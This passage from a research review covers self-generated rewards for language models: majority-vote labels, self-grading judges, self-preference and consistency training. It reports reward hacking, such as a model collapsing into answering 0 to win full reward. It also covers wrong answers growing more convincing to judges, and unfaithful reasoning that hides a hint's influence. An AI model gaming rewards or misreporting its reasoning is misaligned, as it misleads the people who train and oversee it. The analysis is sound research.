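The proposition also does not account for chance in the vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors that occur because the model's most probable answer is wrong from those that occur because a limited sample produces a different winner. If two possible answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a vote over eight responses picks the less probable one about 29% of the time, with ties split evenly. A vote over 64 does so about 5% of the time. Larger samples can therefore remove the errors due to chance, but when the most probable answer is wrong, they make the model more likely to learn it.

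### Agreement without accuracy

Agreement and accuracy also separate in real training runs. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 and tracked the share of responses that gave the most common answer. With TTRL, this share rose much faster than with correct labels and soon reached its upper limit. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125 and ended at only 22%, so most of the answers the model had learned to agree on were wrong.

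In other experiments, accuracy fell. Rahman and colleagues cite work by Shafayat and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained for a long time on such rewards can improve and then collapse. Rahman and colleagues' own results suggest that this depends heavily on the model and the subject:

| Model and subject | Majority reward | Self-certainty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | Stable performance | Collapse after about 200 steps |
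| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | Sharp rise in reward, then worse performance | Complete collapse |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | Temporary gains, then collapse after 500 steps | Collapse |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, maths | Worse performance despite rising reward | Worse performance despite rising reward |

Only the models with extra training on maths benefited reliably from the majority reward, and self-certainty failed in every setting.

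By step 846, Qwen2.5-3B had collapsed into ending its responses with 0 whatever the question was. Rahman and colleagues print two of these responses, one about a sucrose solution and one about a moment of inertia. In both, the reasoning contained the correct answer (68.4 g and τ₀/*k*), but the final answer was 0. Because the final answers all agreed, each response received the full reward. Zhang and colleagues had warned a year earlier that a model could exploit majority voting in this way.

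This is a degenerate solution, but the collapse proposition doesn't predict it. According to the proposition, the model should converge on the most probable answer to each question, and 0 is unlikely to have been the most probable answer to both of these. The model probably converged on 0 because it uses the same parameters to answer every question, so rewarding it for writing 0 on some questions can make it more likely to write 0 on all of them.

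Wrong labels alone may not be enough to cause a collapse. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct labels with the model's most common wrong answers and kept them fixed during training. With up to 30% of the labels replaced, most models performed about as well as they did with correct labels. The Qwen models still improved on maths and science with 70% replaced. This suggests that part of the danger in TTRL comes from labels that change along with the model. The comparison is inexact, though, because the remaining labels in these experiments were all correct, and the majority reward may have produced more wrong labels.

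Wilson and colleagues cite *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (Bingxiang He and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that these rewards can reinforce a model's existing preferences whether or not they are correct. If the rewards do only that, longer training will make the model more confident without making it better informed.

### Random rewards as a control

Even when a model improves, rewarding it for agreement may not be the cause. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025), whose results Rahman and colleagues cite, found that random or incorrect rewards sometimes raised scores as much as correct ones. The effect appeared in Qwen models, and Rahman and colleagues note that findings of this kind often fail to carry over to Llama.

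Much of the evidence for majority and confidence rewards also comes from Qwen models, so improvement over the untrained model is weak evidence that these rewards work. A better experiment would also train a copy of the same model on random rewards and repeat the comparison with another model family. Researchers also need to check how they prompt the untrained model, since a formatting mistake like the stray space in the ICM prompts can exaggerate the gain.

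A random reward shouldn't push the model in any direction on average, because it is unrelated to the content of the responses and its positive and negative advantages cancel out over many samples. Wilson and colleagues compared the update from a random reward with the update from correct labels and found almost no similarity for any number of questions. Any improvement from random rewards must come from some other part of the training process. That part might also contribute to the improvement from a majority reward, in addition to whatever the agreement contributes.

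### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson and colleagues point out that in the original TTRL experiment on MATH-500, single responses after training were more accurate on average than the initial majority vote, which scored 66.4%. That can't happen in the 100-problem example, so some information must have passed from one question to another.

They explain this by noting that all the questions in a batch change the same parameters, so the model's output on each question is affected mostly by the others. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, they measured a question's own contribution at less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still raised the expected accuracy on 82% of them.

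A wrong label therefore does little harm unless many wrong labels push the model in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues make this precise by comparing the majority update with the update from correct labels. Let *R* be the size of the part of the majority update that points in an unrelated direction, divided by the size of the correct update. Then

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

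*B* is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong majority. For a single question, the typical size of an error is *s<sub>e</sub>* and the typical size of a correct update is *s<sub>g</sub>*. The average similarity in direction is ρ<sub>*e*</sub> between two errors and ρ<sub>*g*</sub> between two correct updates. Both averages are 0 if there is no shared direction.

Suppose 30% of the majorities are wrong, the errors are as large as the correct updates, and ρ<sub>*g*</sub> is 0.02, close to the value that Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors share no direction, *R* is 0.22 for a batch of 256 questions and 0.04 for a batch of 10,000. If the errors are as similar to each other as the correct updates are, *R* is 0.35 and 0.30 for the same batch sizes. No batch is large enough to bring it close to 0 in this case, because the shared part of the errors doesn't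 average out.

The errors of majority voting turned out to be almost unrelated. For five models from the Qwen and Llama families, Wilson and colleagues estimated the similarity in direction between the expected majority update and the expected correct update. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and a negative value means opposed ones. Every estimate was 1 within the margin of error. They then compared several rewards on responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

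| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Similarity to the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct rewards, about 20% reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards, about 20% reversed according to response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Agreement with one randomly chosen response | 18.9% | 0.96 |
| Intuitor's self-certainty | not applicable | 0.90 |
| Response length alone | not applicable | −0.42 |

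Reversing a fifth of the rewards at random did not measurably change the update's direction. But when the same number were reversed by a rule that took rewards from long correct responses and gave them to short incorrect ones, the update kept almost none of its original direction. Self-certainty has a milder version of this problem because it favours confident responses on every question. On instruction-tuned Llama models, its similarity was only 0.76–0.79 even after correcting for response length, which is consistent with its poor results in Rahman and colleagues' experiments.

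Training on majority votes still worked less well than training on correct labels. After 20 steps with Qwen3-4B-Base, the results on MATH-500 were as follows:

| | Majority reward | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in single-response accuracy | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Gain in 64-response majority vote | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

The majority reward mainly brought single responses closer to the vote, as expected from the 100-problem example. The vote also improved slightly. Of the 66 hardest problems on which the original majority was wrong, 13 now had a correct majority, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

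Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that matching updates at each step doesn't guarantee matching results at the end. Over the nine steps they checked, errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Their training runs were also short. Rahman and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-3B improve for a while and collapse only after 500 steps, so the two sets of results may describe different stages of the same process.

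### When a wrong majority becomes fixed

Wilson and colleagues expect the cancellation to fail when many questions trigger the same misconception, or when repeated training on the same questions makes errors build up. The second condition is common in TTRL, since a developer may train on a small test for hundreds of steps. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model's answers to individual questions become fixed.

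They used multiple-choice questions with ten options and had the models answer with a single letter. They counted a question as decided once one letter reached a probability of 95%. In the question sets on which they continued training for 300 steps, 1,792 questions reached this threshold, and no other answer overtook the winner on any of them.

The outcome is often settled long before that point. If two answers start with similar probabilities, luck in the first few votes can put the runner-up ahead. The reward then favours the new leader and widens its lead. In the simplest version of Hwang and colleagues' model, the runner-up's chance of winning is approximately

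$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma}\right).$$

The initial gap *g* is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, η is the effective size of each training step, and σ̄ measures the accumulated randomness in the votes. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If √η σ̄ is 0.2 and the two answers start at 35% and 32%, the runner-up wins about 33% of the time. If they start at 40% and 27%, it wins only about 2.5% of the time. Under the collapse proposition, by contrast, the initial leader always wins.

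In a real network, updates to the less popular answers also change the balance between the two leaders. Hwang and colleagues measured these effects before training and used them to simulate each race. The simulations predicted the outcomes better than a statistical model fitted to those outcomes, even though nothing in the simulations was fitted to them. The Brier score improved by 0.057 to 0.084 in the new settings they tried. The formula without these effects performed badly.

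Reducing the luck in the votes isn't always desirable. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions. Smaller training steps or larger votes would, other things being equal, make the wrong answer more likely to win on those questions. Questions also interfere with each other. When 64 questions shared parameters, the initial leader won on 68% of them, compared with 83% without sharing. These results cover single-letter answers and models of at most 7 billion parameters, and Hwang and colleagues leave long written reasoning for later work.

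### Remedies

**Filtering questions or votes.** A developer can train only on questions where the pseudo-label seems trustworthy. *SelectTTRL* chooses a subset of the questions and leaves the training rule unchanged. *MS-TTRL* (2026) lists other methods that filter by confidence or uncertainty. Filtering can remove narrow votes, which are the most likely to have been decided by luck. But in the earlier example, the leading answer has a probability of 60% in both the 70 good problems and the 30 bad ones, so a stricter threshold would keep all 100 or none.

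*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single label discards the rest of the vote, and proves that the majority reward can't contain more information about correctness than the responses themselves. This doesn't mean that the discarded votes can identify the right answer. If we gave each answer a reward equal to its share of the vote, the wrong answer to each of the 30 problems would receive 0.6 and the right one 0.4. Rewarding agreement with a randomly chosen response has the same effect on average, and in Wilson and colleagues' comparison it did slightly worse than the majority reward.

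Other methods also use the model's confidence. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) describes a measure that takes the *k* most probable tokens at a position and averages their negative log probabilities. The average is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other *k* − 1 are then very improbable. Yang and colleagues use a similar measure to weight the votes. They also combine the confidence scores from successive training steps and correct for how these scores change as the model learns. One version of their method scored 23.5% on AIME 2024, 56.5% on AMC and 81.5% on MATH-500, which is 1 to 4 points above TTRL but far below the model trained on correct answers.

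Yang and colleagues also reduce the weight of questions on which the model gives very few distinct answers, meaning three or fewer in 32 responses. This should slow the model's convergence on one answer, but it applies whether the majority answer is right or wrong. Variety matters more for questions with several valid solutions, because a majority reward treats all but the most common solution as mistakes. *MS-TTRL* was designed for such questions. However, variety alone is a poor sign that training is going well. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments with a few correctly labelled maths problems, Llama gave more varied responses than Qwen but generalised less from its training.

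Zhang and colleagues reward a model for consistent reasoning. After each reasoning step in a response, they compute the probability the model assigns to each answer that appeared in its sampled responses. A response scores well if its own final answer is the most probable one at most steps and any exceptions come early. On MMLU, the response's own answer was the most probable at 82% of the steps in correct responses and 24% in incorrect ones.

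This check might catch a model that calculates 68.4 g and then writes 0, but only while some responses still end with 68.4 g, because the method compares answers the model has given. The measured benefits are also small. On MATH-500, the method beat TTRL by 0.2 to 0.4 points on the three models tested, a difference of one or two problems.

A developer can freeze the labels by collecting the majority answers once, from the original model, and keeping them fixed. The model then can't raise its reward by making its responses agree on 0, because the labels no longer change with its answers. But the original mistakes stay in the labels, and training makes less progress. Wilson and colleagues found that frozen labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the update that correct labels would have. They recommend fresh labels and a steady supply of new, varied questions,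 so that errors don't accumulate. A developer who wants to train on one small test doesn't have that supply and has to choose between the risks of fresh and frozen labels.

Hwang and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues (2026) observed an early period in which the right answer survives only as a minority, after which a wrong majority is almost impossible to reverse. Lin and colleagues detect this period during training from how often answers flip. Hwang and colleagues' predictions could identify undecided questions before training starts. Neither method shows which competing answer is right, but both could help a developer decide where a few human labels would be most useful.

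Rahman and colleagues had some success by preparing the model before reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B learned from majority rewards after they fine-tuned it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning, and it learned more if they had first trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the final solutions without the reasoning didn't help. The majority reward still needed no labels, but Rahman and colleagues had selected the 43,500 worked solutions by checking that their final answers were correct.

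## Models that grade their own answers and their own coherence

Majority rewards need short answers that a program can match, but two good essays rarely use the same words. To reward a model for essays or advice, a developer can have a language model, called an LLM judge, grade each text. If the judge is also the model being trained, the model's reward is the grade it gives its own work.

### The self-rewarding loop

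Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested an early version of this idea. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train the reward model once and then freeze it, so its mistakes limit what the main model can learn. Yuan and colleagues hoped that a model grading itself would become a better judge as it became a better writer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of grading that matched human rankings. Each round then had four steps:

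1. **Write.** The model answers each new prompt four times.
2. **Grade.** The same model scores each answer out of 5, three times over, and a program averages the scores.
3. **Pair.** The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a preferred and a rejected answer.
4. **Train.** An algorithm called direct preference optimisation makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The updated model writes and grades in the next round.

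| | Before the loop | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (first model = 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge during the loop, but most of the gain came earlier, from grading examples made by people, which raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Some of the higher win rate may also come from length, because judges tend to give longer answers higher scores. When the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts blind, later models also had a larger advantage over the starting model. But they ran only two rounds of self-grading and left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own judge.

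Later results are mixed. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the loop gave limited gains, some of which may have reflected length rather than real improvement. A separate reward model trained on outside preference data worked better. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had the model grade individual steps in maths problems, and reports that the model improved at both solving and judging over several rounds. A single step of a calculation may be easier to grade than a whole essay. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees, but its reward is the probability the model gives to its own response, so the guarantees apply to confidence rewards, not written verdicts.

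### How scores can rise while quality stands still

Luck alone can make a system appear to improve. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) consider a program that tries 99 changes to a system, none of which helps, and keeps any change that scores higher than the current best. If the scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, then on average the program will keep about four changes and the reported score will rise by 2.5 standard deviations of the error. Testing the final system on fresh tasks with an unbiased grader would show no gain.

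Fresh tasks won't help if the judge has a systematic bias. Suppose a model's essays are always worth 5 out of 10, but the judge adds points for quotations. If the judge always adds 0.25 points per quotation, its scores will rise from 5 to 6, 7 and 8 as the model learns to include 0, 4, 8 and then 12 quotations. The scores can rise by the same amounts even if every essay contains four quotations, if the judge changes during training and its bonus per quotation grows from 0 to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 points.

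| | Fixed judge, fooled | Changing judge |
|---|---|---|
| True quality in every round | 5 | 5 |
| Reported scores | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Original judge's score for the last essays | 8 | 5 |
| Latest judge's score for the first essays | 5 | 8 |

A developer can therefore detect a changed judge by asking it to regrade old essays. Chen and colleagues call this change "criterion drift" and note that it can raise scores by itself. Freezing the judge prevents drift, but rising scores from a frozen judge still don't prove that the essays improved. An unbiased judge grading essays that had improved from 5 to 8 would give the same scores as the fooled judge in the table.

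Telling those two cases apart requires a check from outside the loop, and another language model may not be independent enough to provide it. If a second judge gives half as much credit for quotations as the fooled judge, it will still report an improvement of 1.5 points.

### A test with a hidden answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a similar loop on school maths problems, whose answers can be checked. Qwen3-4B answered each question four times, judged its own answers without seeing the solution, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%. The share of correct answers went from 21% to 20%.

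To find out whether the judge had changed or been fooled, Zhou had the original model grade wrong answers from before and after training. Its acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the wrong answers had become more convincing to an unchanged judge. They also convinced models from other companies. These are the results from one of his three runs:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
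|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points. This suggests that self-grading caused the problem, not the training algorithm.

The conditions made the problem unusually severe. Zhou stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between the acceptance rate and the accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so higher accuracy limits the gap. When the model could reason, it was right about 84% of the time before training, and the gap was only 9 percentage points. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B, the acceptance rate rose in only three of five runs.

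Zhou addressed this by making the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the one it was grading. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the solution. When used as a training reward, a version in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer kept false acceptances near zero but didn't make the model more accurate.

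The remedy depends on the judge being good at the task. Here the judge could solve 93% of the problems with reasoning, but only about 20% without it. On coding tasks, answering before grading made a weaker judge slightly less reliable. The method also needs answers that a program can match, so it can't grade the essays that developers wanted a judge for.

### Whether models favour their own answers

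*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied a more specific bias called self-preference, in which a model rates its own text above text that people consider equally good. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which.

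All three models tended to choose their own work. If two models judged their work by the same standard, the rates at which each chose its own would add up to 1. For every pair, the rates added up to more than 1, so the models' standards must have differed in ways that favoured their own work.

The models could also recognise their own writing to some extent. GPT-4 did so 73.5% of the time, and fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to over 90%. Models that recognised their own summaries more reliably also preferred them more strongly. When the researchers swapped the authorship labels on one of the two collections, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary labelled as theirs. This suggests recognition contributes to the preference, but a model may also prefer its own summaries because it writes in the style it rates highest.

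Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of these summaries, so the experiment can't show how much of GPT-4's preference was bias and how much was due to better writing. Later studies try to separate the two. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted estimate of quality from the score a judge gives itself. If a judge gives its own answer 8 and a rival's 7, and the trusted scores are the same, it shows no bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests whether, on questions the judge answered badly, it prefers its own answer more often than a similarly bad one from another model.

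Controlling for quality can remove a judge's apparent preference for its own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges and found that Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw preference for its own selections, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After controlling for quality, the study found no significant self-preference on average. The judges varied substantially, though, so an average near zero doesn't show that any particular judge is unbiased. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other studies in which judges favoured models from their own family even after adjusting for quality. A developer should therefore measure the bias of the judge they plan to use instead of relying on an average.

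There is less evidence on whether self-preference grows over repeated rounds. *Pride and prejudice* (2024), which *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) cites, concludes that models amplify self-bias in self-refinement, where a model criticises and rewrites its own text. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a proof by Ren and colleagues (2024) that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's initial biases if the model learns from its prompt roughly according to Bayes' theorem. In a longer version of Zhou's experiment, the judge's acceptance rate stayed near 90% over five rounds while accuracy barely changed. This may not be self-preference, because unrelated judges accepted many of the same mistakes.

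### Agreement between writing and checking

A model can also reject its own answers. In 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model labels its own answers correct in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*. They call the prompt that requests an answer the generator query and the prompt that checks it the validator query.

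A model that approved of everything would be perfectly consistent. For some tasks, Li and colleagues prevented this by randomly asking for either a correct or an incorrect answer. If *r* is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, *g* is what the model writes and *v* is its verdict (1 for "true", −1 for "false"), then

$$c = \mathbf{1}\big[\,r = v(x,\, g(x, r))\,\big].$$

Always answering "true" now scores only about 50%. For other tasks, the model had to choose between two texts in random order. GPT-4 averaged 76% and the open model Alpaca-30B averaged 60%. But the score can't detect mistakes that a model makes both when writing and when checking. A model that offers 98,815 as the correct answer to 89,541 − 9,374, and 80,167 as the incorrect one, gets full marks if it repeats the mistake when checking.

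Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca-30B on the cases where its answers and verdicts agreed, and repeated the process. One of their six tasks was "plan arithmetic", in which the model changes one number in a sum to reach a new total:

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, all tasks | 65% | 86% | 93% | 94% |
| Quality of written answers, all tasks | 64% | 76% | 77% | 74% |
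| Accuracy of verdicts, all tasks | 80% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| Consistency, plan arithmetic | 71% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct answers, plan arithmetic | 44% | 63% | 63% | 48% |

The first round of fine-tuning improved both how the model wrote answers and how it checked them, probably because an answer is more likely to be right when it also passes the model's own check. Fine-tuning on all the answers, including those that failed the check, did not improve consistency. In later rounds, consistency kept rising but quality did not. On plan arithmetic, the model lost most of its improvement while its consistency score stayed at 97%.

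The prompts suggest a possible reason. In one problem, the model must change exactly one number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 so that the total is 52. Changing the 4 to a 1 works. But the validator query checks only whether the new sum is right, so 4 × 10 + 3 × 4 = 52 would also pass, even though it changes two numbers. A model trained to pass this check could learn to ignore the harder part of the instruction, even if the validator judged every sum correctly.

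### Training a judge on its own verdicts

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, use consistency to train the judge itself. Their judge compares two responses, writes a critique and names the better one. It does this eight times for each pair, with each verdict *yⱼ* equal to −1 for response A or 1 for response B. The pseudo-label is

$$\hat y = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\tfrac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} y_j + \text{average of this pair's earlier pseudo-labels}\Big).$$

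If five of the eight verdicts favour A (−1) and three favour B (+1), their average is −0.25. Adding an average of 0.5 from the earlier pseudo-labels gives 0.25, so the label is B even though most of the current verdicts favour A. Verdicts that match the label receive a reward of 1, and the others receive −1. A matching verdict receives another 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar to the rest. The earlier labels limit drift because a sudden change in the judge can't immediately change the labels it learns from, but they can also preserve early mistakes.

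With Qwen3-8B, the average score on five tests of judging was as follows:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Human labels | 72.5 |
| Majority-vote labels (TTRL) | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM | 73.5 |
| ConsistRM without the critique reward | 72.2 |
| ConsistRM without earlier labels | 70.4 |

The pseudo-labels' agreement with human labels also rose from 80% to 91.5% during training, which is evidence that a changing judge can improve. But with Qwen3-8B, ConsistRM beat training on human labels only when it included the critique reward, which the model trained on human labels didn't receive. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, it was slightly ahead even without that reward, at 70.3 compared with 69.8. The method still uses some human labels, because the researchers needed them to remove pairs that the model already judged correctly all eight times. When they replaced the reward for similar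 critiques with one for the model's confidence in the tokens it generated, Qwen3-4B's results got worse, which they attribute to reward hacking.

### Coherence as an alignment target

Some writers on AI alignment want to train models for coherence more generally. They worry that reinforcement learning gives a model habits that depend on the situation, so it behaves like a collection of different characters. One proposal is to reword each prompt in many ways and penalise the model for responding differently. For a prompt *x* and a rewording *x*′, the penalty could be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *p*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *x*) and *p*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *x*′), or the distance between the activations the two prompts produce.

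The best argument for this is that it could make safety tests more informative. If a model refuses a dangerous request in one wording but complies when the request is part of a story, testers who try only the first wording learn little about how the model responds to the second. Proponents also hope the model will learn more general concepts, and that unifying its values gradually will give people time to notice bad ones.

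Penalising a model for responding differently to equivalent prompts doesn't favour the safer response. Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time in plain wording and 40% of the time in a story. The divergence between these responses is 0.55 nats, and it falls to 0 whether the model refuses both versions 90% of the time or never refuses either. Someone has to decide which response is right, or combine the penalty with an outside reward, as Pres and colleagues recommend. Someone also has to decide which prompts are equivalent. "Alice and Bob are talking" and "Alice is talking with her friend" may need different answers if the user then asks about Bob.

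A useful experiment would train a small model only on harmless rewordings and then measure whether it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. If it did, training for consistency would have improved more than just the wording of the model's answers.

Another possible target is the model's account of itself. A model can be consistent within one conversation but not across several, so developers could ask about its values in many separate contexts and compare the replies. A stable account would give developers definite claims to test, but a model could learn to recite the same values without acting on them.

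Others would use coherence as a warning signal rather than a training target, much as engineers monitor the stability of power grids instead of waiting for a blackout. They suggest that before a model visibly fails, its reasoning may become more sensitive to wording and contain more small contradictions. Researchers would need to show that these signs appear before failures and don't cause too many false alarms. Even then, this method would miss a model that consistently pursued a bad goal.

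### Coherent pursuit of bad aims

A more ambitious claim is that coherence and safety rise together. On this view, a system full of contradictions will plan badly, so an AI system can't be both extremely capable and deeply misaligned for long. The first half of the argument, that contradictions hurt planning, is plausible. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a system fails if it loses track of its goal at any of them. A system with an 80% chance of staying on track at each step will finish about 1% of such tasks, while one with a 99% chance will finish about 82%.

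But those figures don't depend on whether the task is to develop a vaccine or to empty someone's bank account. Coherence helps a system achieve its goal, whether the goal is good or bad. A fraudster, for example, needs consistent accounts, a consistent story and a plan whose steps fit together. If capable systems tend to be coherent, that is a reason to worry more about their goals.

Defenders of the claim can reply that harmful goals are incoherent because reason requires every agent to respect others. That is a substantial ethical claim that they would have to establish separately. Even if it were true, a score based on reworded prompts or matching self-descriptions wouldn't measure that kind of coherence, so a model with harmful goals could still score high.

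Greater coherence could prevent accidents in a system with good goals. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer, and some of those errors might disappear if models kept track of what they were doing. Training for coherence would also make a system with bad goals more effective. Some critics therefore suggest training only experimental models this way, so that researchers can study coherent misbehaviour before it appears in products. However, this research might also help developers build dangerous systems sooner.

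## Matching a model's self-descriptions to its behaviour

*Self-CTRL* opens with two replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The first is a statement that it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination. In the second, it follows an instruction to argue that non-Western thinkers should be ignored. The inconsistency appears only when the two replies are compared, which anyone who can run the model can do. Some researchers now want to train models on this kind of comparison.

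### Changing the description or the behaviour

In March 2026, Pres and colleagues first published their case for directly rewarding a model when its self-descriptions match its behaviour. Ordinary training scores each output separately, so a model can learn to describe itself plausibly in one conversation and act differently in another without losing reward. Pres and colleagues expect the descriptions produced by their approach to help people audit models, and they want to use good descriptions as a standard for improving behaviour.

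A model might describe itself by comparing two cases ("I would refuse this request but not that one"), summarising many ("I get about 70% of maths questions right"), or explaining its internal mechanisms or how fine-tuning changed it. Pres and colleagues suggest asking a model to write a prompt that would make it break a given rule, then running the prompt to check. They also suggest that a model trained to predict the positions of planets could learn to state the law behind its predictions. The stated law would have to be simpler than the model, or it would only restate the predictions.

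Description training fixes a mismatch by changing what the model says about itself, and behaviour training by changing what it does. With the notation from the background section, both are parts of one update to the parameters θ:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\,\big(\lambda\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_{\text{meta}} \mid x_{\text{meta}})\big)\Big].$$

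The first gradient is the change to the parameters that makes the behaviour *y* more probable, and the second does the same for the description *y*<sub>meta</sub>. The consistency score φ determines how strongly to apply them. If λ is 1, only the behaviour changes, and if λ is 0, only the description does. The model writes each without seeing the other, so it can't adjust one to fit the other within a single reply.

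Suppose a model says that it refuses all requests for medical dosages, but it refuses only 40% of them. Training its descriptions could make it say that it refuses about 40%, while training its behaviour could make it refuse them all. If both can change, the model could also end up saying that it never refuses and never refusing. All three outcomes are consistent, so someone has to decide whether to hold the description or the behaviour fixed.

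### How well untrained models describe themselves

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers to psychological questionnaires predicted their behaviour. The 12 models, which ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered two standard questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" personality traits and one on self-regulation. The models also did tasks adapted from psychology that measured sycophancy, risk-taking, social bias and honesty. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

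Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% by chance. The larger models did somewhat better, but only the largest Qwen model, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

Telling a model to be agreeable had a similar result. With one wording of the instruction, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness was associated with about 50 times the odds that the model had received the instruction, while the same rise in measured sycophancy was associated with only 1.03 times the odds. Other wordings had small and inconsistent effects on sycophancy.

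These results are weaker evidence of false self-descriptions than they look. A high self-rating for agreeableness isn't a claim that the model will give in to users on moral dilemmas, even if agreeable people tend to. Han and colleagues also looked for correlations between self-ratings and behaviour within each model, as its answers varied with the prompt and the sampling settings. If a model's self-rating never changes, it can't correlate with behaviour, however accurate it is. Instruction tuning had made most of the ratings more stable, which may have made real links harder to find. But the results do show that their questionnaires predict a model's behaviour poorly.

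*Self-CTRL* ran a more direct test in 2026. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a rule about how it handles a type of request. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the rule and wrote new requests that Llama should accept or refuse according to it. Llama was much less cautious than its rules described, accepting nearly all the requests it should have accepted but refusing only 36% of those it should have refused.

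Models sometimes describe themselves correctly without being trained to. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models could then describe their code as insecure.

### What a faithfulness test can establish

A model's written reasoning is also a kind of self-description, because it looks like an account of how the model reached its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether such accounts are accurate. They gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A, which pushed the models towards choosing A on the next question. The models often chose A and gave reasons for it, but didn't mention the pattern.

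Suppose a model answers 200 questions, and 50 of its answers switch to the hinted option when we add a hint. If 10 of the explanations for those answers mention the hint, 40 leave it out. Some answers may have switched by chance, so we should also ask the questions twice without a hint. If 5 answers switch to the option the hint would have suggested, the hint changed about 45 answers, and at least about 35 explanations left out a hint that changed the answer.

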